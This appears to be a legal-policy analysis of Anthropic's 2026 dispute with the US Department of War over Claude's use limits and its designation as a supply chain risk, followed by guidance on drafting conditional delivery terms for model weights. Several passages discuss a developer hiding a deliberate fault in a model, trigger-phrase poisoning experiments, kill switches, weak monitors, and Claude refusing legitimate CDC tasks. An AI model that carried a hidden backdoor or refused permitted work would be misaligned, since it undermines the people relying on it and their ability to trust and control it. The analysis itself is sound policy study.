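In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and let the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

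An "any lawful use" term lets the customer use the model for any lawful purpose without the developer's approval. In practice, the customer's lawyers are the first to interpret what the law allows. The developer can object to a lawful use or decline to renew the contract, but it can't call the use a breach.

The Department argued for the term on the grounds that elected leaders and their officials should make military decisions, and that no supplier should have a veto. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the Department makes military decisions but gave a separate reason for each prohibition. He thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what surveillance could do. A developer is well placed to judge how reliable its own model is. It has less obvious authority to decide how far a government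 may watch its citizens, although it can refuse to sell a product for that purpose.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the Department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

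Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, so his remark deserves somewhat less weight. Still, a developer might have reason to be sceptical, since the monitor in Claude Gov could neither block a request nor report one to Anthropic.

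### Could Anthropic interrupt a military operation?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat operations. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to do this. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The Department later told the court that access to a deployed model was not its "true concern".

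Anthropic answered that a deployed model's weights don't change by themselves and that nobody at the company can access them. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated this to the appeals court in Washington in April. By then the Department had largely stopped disputing it.

The Department still worried that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and political judgements, or a deliberate fault, into the next version before handing it over. Anthropic replied that each new Claude model completely replaces the old one, and that cloud providers and the Department test it before anyone uses it. The testers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

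Such tests could miss a well-hidden fault. In the poisoning experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues, models produced gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, which a tester who didn't know it would probably never type. But any supplier of a closed model could hide such a fault, and the Department conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models. It offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it didn't claim to have found any tampering when it audited the Claude models it already had. Its remaining argument was that it trusted Anthropic less than other suppliers.

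A static model can also fail to do a task because it refuses, even if no one has tampered with it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version, which had stricter limits than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice and no complaint from the CDC about the solution. The appeals court took refusals more seriously. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion".

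A customer may need the supplier's help to get past refusals like those the CDC encountered, even though they aren't sabotage. A public health agency can wait a few days for that help, but a military unit may not be able to. The Department could reduce the risk by testing Claude on realistic missions in advance, though it couldn't test every situation.

A contract can also cause delay. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Nothing technical would stop an officer from going ahead without calling, but a conscientious officer might wait for an answer. The Department therefore had a reasonable objection to this arrangement, even though Anthropic had no off switch.

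The two sides also argued about a real operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and said that Anthropic had raised the matter with Palantir, a defence software company. Michael wrote that the question made the Department doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, so asking a contractor was one of its few ways to find out what Claude was doing.

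### Two rulings under two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one. The courts were reviewing separate designations made under two laws, and Congress had defined "supply chain risk" differently in each.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
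| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Similar acts, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Do openly declared restrictions count? | No | Yes |
| New versions of the model | Many suppliers could tamper with updates, and the Department decides when to install them | The Department needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one |
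| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin read the older law as a defence against covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term, and explaining why, is quite different. Lin also found that the Department had skipped required steps. For example, it never explained which milder measures it had considered, although it could have used ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude.

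Judges Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, and Neomi Rao held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On their reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks can be manipulation that denies the Department some of the product's functions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

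The majority answered Anthropic's point about the missing kill switch by pointing to future versions of the model. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Department will need newer models, and Anthropic will decide how to train them.

This is hard to dispute as a description of military needs. The jump in OpenAI's results on the Zero Energy test shows how quickly a military that kept an old model could fall behind its opponents.

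However, the Department's need for the next version doesn't give Anthropic any power over the current one. If a new Claude refused too many tasks, the Department could reject it and keep the old model while it looked for another supplier. Anthropic can withhold an improvement or attach unwelcome limits to it, but it can't stop an operation that already relies on Claude. Anthropic's control over future versions is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a threat to national security, although the 2018 law may be broad enough to allow that.

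The courts also disagreed about whether the Department needed such a drastic measure. Contractors had built Claude into their products, so cancelling the Department's own contract with Anthropic wouldn't have removed it everywhere. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can also deal with risky subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of each contractor's possible uses of Claude. A company that builds a model into many products could have the same difficulty removing it, so it should keep a list of where each copy runs.

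Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

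The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two interpretations are compatible. The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because both courts applied the same part of the Constitution to largely the same events. Lin relied on the timing and on angry public statements by Trump and Hegseth. The Department had accepted the use limits for two years and given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, and it raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible deal: "I think we are very close here." The D.C. Circuit concluded that Anthropic lost the business because it refused the term, regardless of what it had said in public.

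Lin's account explains more of this evidence. It is odd that Michael was still trying to agree a contract with Anthropic if its refusal alone had made it a security risk. But the Department had made its demand before most of the public argument, and a customer can lose trust in a supplier during a negotiation without intending to punish the supplier for its speech.

### Appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that the panel's ruling conflicts with Lin's and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required. The panel had called any failure to give notice harmless, because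 Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind.

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels.

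The government had also appealed a temporary order that Lin made in March. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so it may now resume. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including the ban across all federal agencies and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic.

### The Defense Department's guide to AI rights

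A customer that can modify a model on its own depends less on the supplier's next version. In August 2025, before the dispute, the Defense Department published a guide for its contracting officers on acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Department wants the right to modify and upgrade these systems "with or without" the contractor's participation. The Department hopes to avoid problems that delayed earlier purchases and to adapt its systems as threats change.

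To retrain a model without its supplier, a buyer needs both permission and the files.

| Item | What the buyer would need to receive | What it would need permission to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Readable weights, with the architecture and training code | Change them, keep the result and let another contractor work on them |
| Data | The fine-tuning examples and any data collected for the project | Train this model and its successors, including another supplier's |
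| Documentation | Training settings, known faults, and safety tests with past results | Share it with a replacement contractor and update it |

The right to bring in another contractor matters most if the Department doesn't have enough specialists of its own. Without that right, the Department could own a complete set of files and still need the original supplier to work on them.

Under long-standing US defence procurement rules, the government's rights in custom software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can normally use and share the software freely. If the costs were shared, it can normally let other contractors use the software for government work. If the developer paid, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the government usually starts with the seller's standard licence and negotiates any extra rights it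 needs.

These rules give the Department a weak claim to a leading general-purpose model. Private investors pay for most of the development, and Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Department was worth at most $200 million over two years. A developer is unlikely to hand over its main product for that amount. The Department has a better claim to what it pays for directly, such as military test questions, labelled examples and a fine-tuned variant. But a variant is only useful with the underlying model, so the contract has to cover what happens to both if the supplier leaves.

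The guide addresses a different kind of dependence from the "any lawful use" demand. It covers who may change the system, while the demand covers what the Department may do with it.

| | Supplier limits the uses | Any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer can't retrain the model** | Supplier controls permitted uses and future versions | Customer chooses the uses, but the model may still refuse and only the supplier can change that |
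| **Customer can retrain the model** | Customer can remove refusals, but would breach the contract by using the model for a prohibited purpose | Customer controls both the model and its uses, within the law |

In the dispute with Anthropic, the Department demanded the top right-hand position. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use", Claude could still have refused tasks and the Department would still have needed new versions. The Department effectively admitted this in court when it said that Anthropic might alter a future model regardless of the Department's contractual rights. The bottom right-hand position is much closer to what the Department wants overall, but it requires readable weights as well as generous terms.

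Even then, fine-tuning doesn't make an old model as capable as a new one. The Department could teach the old model about new equipment or remove an unwanted refusal. For a large gain in ability, it would need a new model from a developer, or the computing power and researchers to train one itself.

### How much control remains with the developer

Anthropic's only remaining technical control over Claude Gov was the behaviour it had already trained into the weights. Trained behaviour works even if nobody at the developer knows what the customer is doing. But it can also block legitimate work, as at the CDC, and the developer can't correct it remotely. If the customer has readable weights, further training will usually remove it.

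A sealed machine could give the developer more control, because it can depend on a key that expires. A military buyer would probably see an expiring key as the kill switch the Department said it feared. Anthropic's best argument in court was that it had no such device, and a developer that relied on expiring keys couldn't make that argument. The parties could reduce the problem by letting the customer hold enough keys to last through an emergency, although that would delay any withdrawal.

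Contractual limits can be much more precise than training. A usage policy can permit the analysis of foreign intelligence and prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, even though the two may be hard for a model to distinguish from a single prompt. But a developer can enforce these limits only if it learns of breaches, and Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or the risk scores. It also relied on the partner companies, which had agreed to the usage policy too, to take it seriously. For a classified deployment, a developer could ask for an inspector with a security clearance who can read the logs and report breaches without revealing the mission. OpenAI has taken a step toward this by promising that researchers with security clearances will advise at Los Alamos.

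The supply of new versions is a commercial form of control, and its strength depends on the alternatives:

cost of losing the supplier in the first year = value of its next version − value of the best alternative + cost of switching

Suppose a company values its supplier's next model at $3 million a year and the best alternative at $2 million, and switching would cost $1.5 million. Leaving would cost the company $2.5 million in the first year and $1 million in each later year, so the supplier could probably get the company to accept some unwelcome terms. If a rival released an equally good model, leaving would cost only the $1.5 million for switching.

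Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors, and the Department gave itself only six months to replace Claude, which suggests that Anthropic had little leverage. But Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the government's interest revived as soon as Anthropic had something its rivals lacked. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the company's new Mythos model. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

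Downloadable models limit how long such an advantage lasts. In mid-2026 they were only months behind closed models at hacking, so a customer that could use them would lose less than a year's progress in that field by leaving its supplier. The gap may be larger for other work, and a customer in a hurry may not be able to accept falling behind.

Withholding updates is also a poor way to prevent misuse. A customer may follow the usage policy to keep its supplier happy, but one that has decided to break the policy can keep using the version it already has, if that version is good enough for the prohibited purpose.

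## How do contracts make delivery conditional on addenda?

A contract can put the technical security terms into addenda, which are separately signed documents, and let the developer withhold the weights and data until the customer has signed them and shown that it can meet them. The developer has the most bargaining power before delivery, because afterwards it can only sue or ask the customer to comply.

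### The documents in the deal

The main agreement covers price, liability, confidentiality, governing law and how either side can end the deal. A statement of work lists what the developer will hand over, ideally file by file, with dates. Each addendum covers a subject that needs its own specialists, such as security or personal data. Splitting the contract this way lets the customer start with hosted access while its security team is still preparing a server.

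The documents can contradict each other. Suppose the statement of work requires delivery of "all model files by 1 March", but the security addendum forbids delivery until an assessor has approved the server. The contract needs an order of precedence to settle which document prevails. A sensible order puts each addendum first on its own subject, then the main agreement, then the statement of work. If the statement of work prevailed over the security addendum, a project manager could override a security condition by entering a delivery date. Bridge and colleagues warn that order forms, which are similar to statements of work, may get less careful legal review.

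Some government buyers set their own rules for which terms take precedence. In autumn 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, issued a clause for contracts involving large language models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting contractor policies and terms of service. A developer selling under this clause can't assume its usual usage policy will prevail.

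### Conditions and promises

A condition precedent is an event that must happen before a party owes a duty. A promise is a commitment that gives the other side a legal claim if it is broken. Contracts often blur the two. If signing an addendum is a condition of delivery, the supplier doesn't have to deliver until the customer signs. If the customer has only promised to sign, the supplier can claim for breach but may still have to deliver.

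| Wording | Must the developer deliver the weights? | Can it claim damages from the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: "The developer will deliver only if the customer has signed the security addendum" | No | No, because the customer broke no promise |
| Promise: "The customer will sign the security addendum by 1 March" | Possibly, unless a court considers the breach serious | Yes, for any loss it can prove |
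| Both | No | Yes |

A developer that mainly wants to keep its weights safe needs the condition. It also needs the promise if it is paying for a custom model and would lose that money if the customer walked away.

Courts can be strict about clearly worded conditions. In *Oppenheimer & Co. v. Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co.* (1995), a sublease depended on one party giving written notice of the landlord's consent by a set date. That party gave the news by telephone in time, but not in writing. New York's highest court held that coming close to meeting an express condition wasn't enough. The court also said it would usually read doubtful wording as a promise, so a drafter who wants a condition should write "only if" or "condition precedent".

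A party can lose the benefit of a condition by ignoring it. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), a draft contract was to take effect only when both companies had signed and exchanged copies. They never did, but one carried out substantial work and the other paid for much of it. The UK Supreme Court found that they had waived the requirement and had a binding contract. If a developer's engineer sends the weights early "for testing", the developer could also be found to have waived its conditions, and it would have lost control of the files. The main agreement should name the one person who can waive a condition, and require that person to do it in writing.

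Signature alone is a weak condition, because a customer can sign a security addendum without having a secure server. The condition should also require evidence, such as an assessor's report or a pass in the competence test for operators. A condition precedent stops working once the developer has delivered, so the customer must also promise to carry out continuing duties, such as installing patches and keeping access lists up to date.

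### Agreements to agree, deadlock and payment

The worst wording is probably "the parties will agree a security addendum before delivery". A court may be unable to enforce it, so a customer that pays for the weights may have no right to receive them. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the UK's House of Lords refused to enforce a bare agreement to negotiate, because each side must be free to withdraw from negotiations. In 1981, New York's highest court similarly refused to enforce a clause that let a shopkeeper renew a lease at a rent "to be agreed upon".

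American courts sometimes enforce a clearer promise to negotiate in good faith. SIGA Technologies had promised to negotiate a licence for a smallpox drug with PharmAthene along the lines of an existing term sheet, then demanded much better terms for itself. In 2015 Delaware's highest court upheld an award of about $113 million to PharmAthene. PharmAthene did not get the licence, however, and a bank that needs a model on its own servers may find money a poor substitute.

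The parties can avoid most of this by attaching the full text of every addendum to the main agreement when they sign it. They should leave blanks only for facts that nobody knows yet, such as the server's location and the names of the people who will have access.

The parties can still reach deadlock over whether the customer has met a condition. An independent expert can decide a factual question, such as whether a server accepts outside connections, within a few weeks. Experts are much less suitable for deciding how much liability a customer should accept, which is another reason to settle commercial terms when the contract is signed. The contract also needs a final date for meeting the conditions. If the customer misses it, the customer could keep hosted access at an agreed price, and either side could cancel the undelivered part.

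Payment should follow the same stages. A developer paid in full at signature has little reason to help the customer qualify. If the customer pays nothing until the weights arrive, the developer bears the full cost of a custom model it may never be able to deliver. Splitting the price also settles what the customer owes if delivery stops halfway.

### What each addendum does about harm

Some addenda prevent harm by keeping the files from a customer that can't protect them. Others help the developer detect a problem, or only let it claim money afterwards.

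| Addendum | What the developer should have before delivery | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or assignment | Signatures from every company that will hold a copy | Compensates |
| Permitted use | A list of applications and users | Prevents misuse by a customer that wants to comply; otherwise compensates |
| Security | An assessor's report on the actual server | Prevents |
| Operator competence | A pass in a practical test | Prevents |
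| Personal data | A legal basis and a list of the data involved | Prevents needless sharing; otherwise compensates |
| Export | A fresh legal check and any government licence | Prevents delivery to barred recipients |
| Audit and incident notice | Working logs and a tested emergency contact | Detects |
| Return or deletion | A register of every copy | Prevents later leaks, if the customer complies |
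| Escrow | A deposit that somebody has loaded and run | Prevents loss of service, but adds a copy that could leak |

**Licence or assignment.** A licence sets out what the customer may do with the files. The on-premises licence drafted by Bridge and colleagues doesn't mention changing the weights, so a customer that wants to retrain the model should add that right. The customer should also ask for permission to make backups, because the draft bans copying unless strictly necessary for permitted use. If the developer built its model on another company's, it must have the right to pass that model on, which it wouldn't need for hosted access. Under an assignment, the developer gives up its rights as owner and can rely only on the limits that the customer has accepted by contract.

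**Permitted use.** A developer can word a limit on use as a boundary of the licence or as a separate promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated terms in a free software licence as boundaries, so a person who ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. That would help a developer only if copyright protects its weights, which is unsettled because a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. Customers worry that the developer might rewrite its acceptable use policy after signature. Bridge and colleagues advise them to get the policy in writing before signing and to insist on a right to consent to material changes or end the contract. A government customer may reject specific limits and demand an "any lawful use" term.

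**Security.** Published templates are mostly written for a supplier that holds the customer's data. For example, the security section in Bridge and colleagues' toolkit requires the supplier to encrypt data, control access and train its staff. Under an on-premises licence, the customer holds the weights, so the developer has to place these duties on the customer. It can copy much of the wording, but should add requirements specific to weights, such as blocking outgoing connections and limiting who can open the files.

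**Operator competence.** The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), a set of draft terms for contracts under English law, includes an optional term that only staff who have completed the supplier's training may operate the system. The term is worth including and easy to check, but attending a course doesn't show that someone can isolate a server outside working hours. The addendum should also require a practical test, and a new one when key staff leave.

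**Personal data.** EU law requires a written contract before one company processes personal data on another's behalf, so the parties need one if the developer's support engineers will see personal data in the customer's logs. If the delivered training data includes personal data, the customer also needs its own legal basis for holding it. Signing the contract doesn't provide that basis, so the developer should withhold the data until the customer has identified one.

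**Audit and incident notice.** Bridge and colleagues propose that the supplier give notice within 24 hours of discovering an actual or suspected incident, and allow one audit a year, with more after an incident. If the supplier refuses, their fallback is notice within 72 hours of "confirmation". The later starting point could matter more than the extra 48 hours, because a company can take weeks to confirm that someone copied a file. For weights, the customer should give notice as soon as it suspects a leak, even if the suspicion later proves wrong.

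**Return or deletion.** The same toolkit gives the supplier 30 days to delete the customer's data and up to 90 more for data on backups. If the parties applied this to weights, a copy could lawfully remain for 120 days after the contract ended. The customer would do better to keep the weights out of ordinary backups from the start and store one encrypted spare copy. It also needs to record fine-tuned variants and contractors' copies so that they can be found and deleted.

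Bridge and colleagues recommend escrow for on-premises customers in a drafting note. Their toolkit's table of contents lists a section on business continuity and supplier insolvency, but the section is missing, so a customer has to write the escrow terms itself. The release events should be narrow enough to prove, for example that the developer has entered liquidation or has issued no security fixes for 60 days. If the customer already has the weights, escrow is mainly useful for training code, fine-tuning examples and the means to produce updates.

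### How the published terms compare

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies buying AI whose uses the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. The Commission also offers a commentary and a lighter version for other AI systems (*Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*). The clauses aren't binding (Inside Privacy, *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*).

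Federal contracting officers can already use the GSA clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. It took effect on 19 October.

| Terms | Who they are for | What the supplier hands over | A term worth borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues | Businesses buying AI | A copy of the model for on-premises use, but only access for hosted use | Rights that depend on the method of delivery |
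| Society for Computers & Law | Suppliers and customers, in separate drafts | Source code for custom software, before each acceptance test and after acceptance | A handover tied to tests |
| European Commission | Public bodies | Technical documentation and instructions at delivery | A definition of delivery that depends on agreed conditions |
| GSA clause | US federal agencies | Guidance and documents the agency needs to configure the model in line with the clause | Notice of changes that weaken safeguards |

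The European Commission comes closest to conditional delivery. It defines delivery as the moment when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. The supplier must first test the system against measures the parties chose in advance, and the buyer can ask for a test in its own environment. These conditions protect the buyer from an unfinished product, but they don't cover whether the buyer is ready to hold the weights, and the supplier is the one who declares that the conditions are met. Private parties could keep this structure, add conditions for the customer, and have an independent assessor make the declaration.

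The EU clauses also include an optional duty to help explain individual decisions, which extends to source code and datasets. A public body might get more access to the training data through this term than through a general request. However, Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as "an empty shell". The article leaves its requirements to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank. If a buyer signs without completing them, the security terms are close to an agreement to agree.

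The Society for Computers & Law's supplier-friendly draft gives the supplier a "circuit-breaker" to stop the model without compensating the customer. Its customer-friendly draft requires a circuit-breaker that works on the customer's instructions, and may also require the supplier to restore earlier versions. An accompanying comment notes that this may be impossible once the system is part of the customer's own environment, unless the supplier still maintains it. A supplier's right to stop a model also has little practical effect if the weights are readable and on someone else's server.

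Under the GSA clause, the government may suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and certain harmful changes, including those that weaken safeguards, within seven days. A contract for delivered weights should impose a similar duty on the customer, because a customer that has the weights can make those changes itself.

### Who owns a fine-tuned version?

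Bridge and colleagues start from the position that the developer owns the original model and the customer owns changes made with its data or specifically for it. This sounds like a clean division, but the customer may not be able to use what it owns. Fine-tuning changes the original weights:

fine-tuned weights = original weights + changes

Anyone with both the original model and the modified version can subtract the original weights from the modified ones and save the changes separately. Engineers can also store the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is often less than 1% of the model's size. But neither the changes nor an adapter will run without the original. If the customer's licence to the original ends, the customer still owns the file but can't lawfully use it.

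A customer should therefore ask for a licence to the original that lasts as long as it needs the variant. If the developer refuses, the customer should at least keep the fine-tuning examples, which it can use with another model. Bridge and colleagues would also require the supplier to export the changes where feasible when the contract ends, help with the move for 90 days and certify that it has destroyed its own copies. Under their main fallback, the developer keeps ownership but gives the customer an exclusive, permanent licence to the variant. Exclusive use matters more than ownership to most customers, whose main fear is that a competitor will get a model trained on their data.

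Public buyers usually have a stronger claim to data than to models. Under the EU clauses, the public body owns the datasets it provides and those the supplier creates or collects under the contract, including cleaned and labelled versions. In the United States, the June draft of the GSA clause protected "Background Data" that contractors already had, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version extends this protection to intellectual property that a contractor developed independently of the contract, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That should help a developer keep its general model. The Defense Department's guide on AI rights suggests that a federal buyer that wants to retrain a model would need to negotiate for more rights.

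### Is distillation allowed?

Customers usually may not distill the model unless the contract permits it. Bridge and colleagues ban distillation designed to replicate or approximate the model, and separately ban using the model to build a competing one. As a fallback, they offer an exception for internal tools that the customer doesn't sell.

That exception applies only to the ban on competing models. A bank that distilled a small internal version of its delivered model could satisfy the exception and still break the other ban. The bank should ask for an express right to distil, with limits on who may use the smaller model and whether it may leave the bank. Apple reportedly got such a right from Google. The developer should also decide whether the security addendum covers the smaller model, because distillation can copy dangerous abilities.

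A ban is hard to enforce on a delivered copy because the developer would need logs, an audit or a suspiciously similar product before it could act.

### Conditions set by export law

The parties can't waive an export rule, so the contract should make compliance a condition of delivery. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some companies from close allies. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about a sixteenth as many operations. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

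Broader US controls remained in place. Sanctions and lists of restricted companies can bar a delivery to a particular customer, and other rules forbid exports that the seller knows will support certain weapons programmes or military users. Even inside the United States, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country, so the developer may need to know who will open the files as well as which company is buying them.

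China's commerce ministry, by contrast, proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

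Under the draft, a Chinese developer could run a model in China for a customer in Singapore but might need permission to install the same model on that customer's machines. Sealing the weights might not remove the need for permission, since the draft covers deployment as well as readable copies.

Rules can change between signature and delivery, so someone should repeat the legal check on the day the files are sent. Later transfers need the same check, because a bank that copies the weights to its own office abroad may be exporting them. The contract should also specify what each side gets if the government refuses permission. A customer that has paid for weights could receive a refund for that stage and keep hosted access, if such access is still lawful.

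### A bank buys a custom model

Suppose a bank pays $10 million for a model that detects fraud and drafts reports for investigators. The bank wants the weights so that it can retrain the model on its own cases, and it also wants the data the developer collects for the project. The parties attach every addendum to the main agreement and divide the deal into stages.

| Stage | Conditions | What the bank receives | Payment |
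|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Main agreement and statement of work signed, full text of addenda attached | Hosted access | $2 million |
| Weights | Licence, use, security, competence, export, audit, deletion and escrow addenda signed; assessor approves the server and staff; export check repeated | Weights, code, documentation and safety tests | $5 million |
| Data | Personal data addendum signed; rights to each dataset confirmed; data store approved | Fine-tuning examples and project data | $2 million |
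| Completion | 90 days of running the weights without an unresolved critical fault | Final documentation | $1 million |

The bank signs in February and starts testing the hosted model. The statement of work records a hash of each model file, so the bank can later confirm it has received the version it tested. In June the assessor finds that the bank's staff took three days to isolate a server in a patching exercise. The condition isn't met, so the developer withholds the weights and the bank doesn't pay the $5 million. The bank hires a contractor for night cover, passes in August and receives the files.

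At the data stage, the developer can't hand over one dataset because it bought the data from a credit agency under a licence that forbids passing it on. The statement of work prices each dataset separately, so the bank can take the others, pay less and negotiate directly with the agency for the missing one. If the contract had priced the data as a single item, one missing permission could have held up the whole stage.

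If the bank had refused to sign the security addendum, it would have kept hosted access and owed nothing for the weights. If the contract had only required the parties to "agree suitable security terms", the bank might have had no way to insist on delivery. The developer might also have felt pressure to send the files anyway, because it would have built the model but not yet received most of its payment.

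### What the developer can do after a leak

Now suppose that, a year after delivery, the bank's contractor copies the weights to a portable drive and someone posts them online. The developer estimates that it will lose $60 million in sales, of which it can prove $40 million. What it can recover is limited by the contract and the bank's resources:

amount recovered = the smallest of (loss it can prove, liability cap, what the bank and its insurers can pay)

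If the contract caps liability at the $10 million price, the developer can recover at most $10 million. A separate cap for security failures could raise that to $30 million. Without a cap, the developer could recover the $40 million if the bank could pay, but many contracts also exclude lost profits, which might be most of the loss. If the contract set a sum payable for a leak, the developer wouldn't have to prove its losses, but courts can refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the interest it protects.

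The cap also gives the bank less reason to prevent a leak. Suppose better security costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. With a $10 million cap, this lowers the bank's expected liability by only $400,000 a year, so on these figures alone the bank would save money by not buying it. The cap would have to be $25 million for the reduction in expected liability to cover the cost. A bank also cares about its reputation and regulators, but the example shows why a developer shouldn't rely on damages in place of inspections.

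Caps in published terms can be much lower. Will reports that GSA limits a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract for cause. That cap protects a supplier from one kind of cost, so it doesn't show what a customer should owe for leaked weights. A developer should set the two sides' caps separately.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It is most useful in the first hours after a leak, when only the contractor and one website may have the file. A court can order them to stop sharing it and preserve evidence, and can penalize anyone who disobeys. The bank's incident notice matters more than almost any other term at this point, because there may be thousands of copies if the bank waits a week to confirm the leak.

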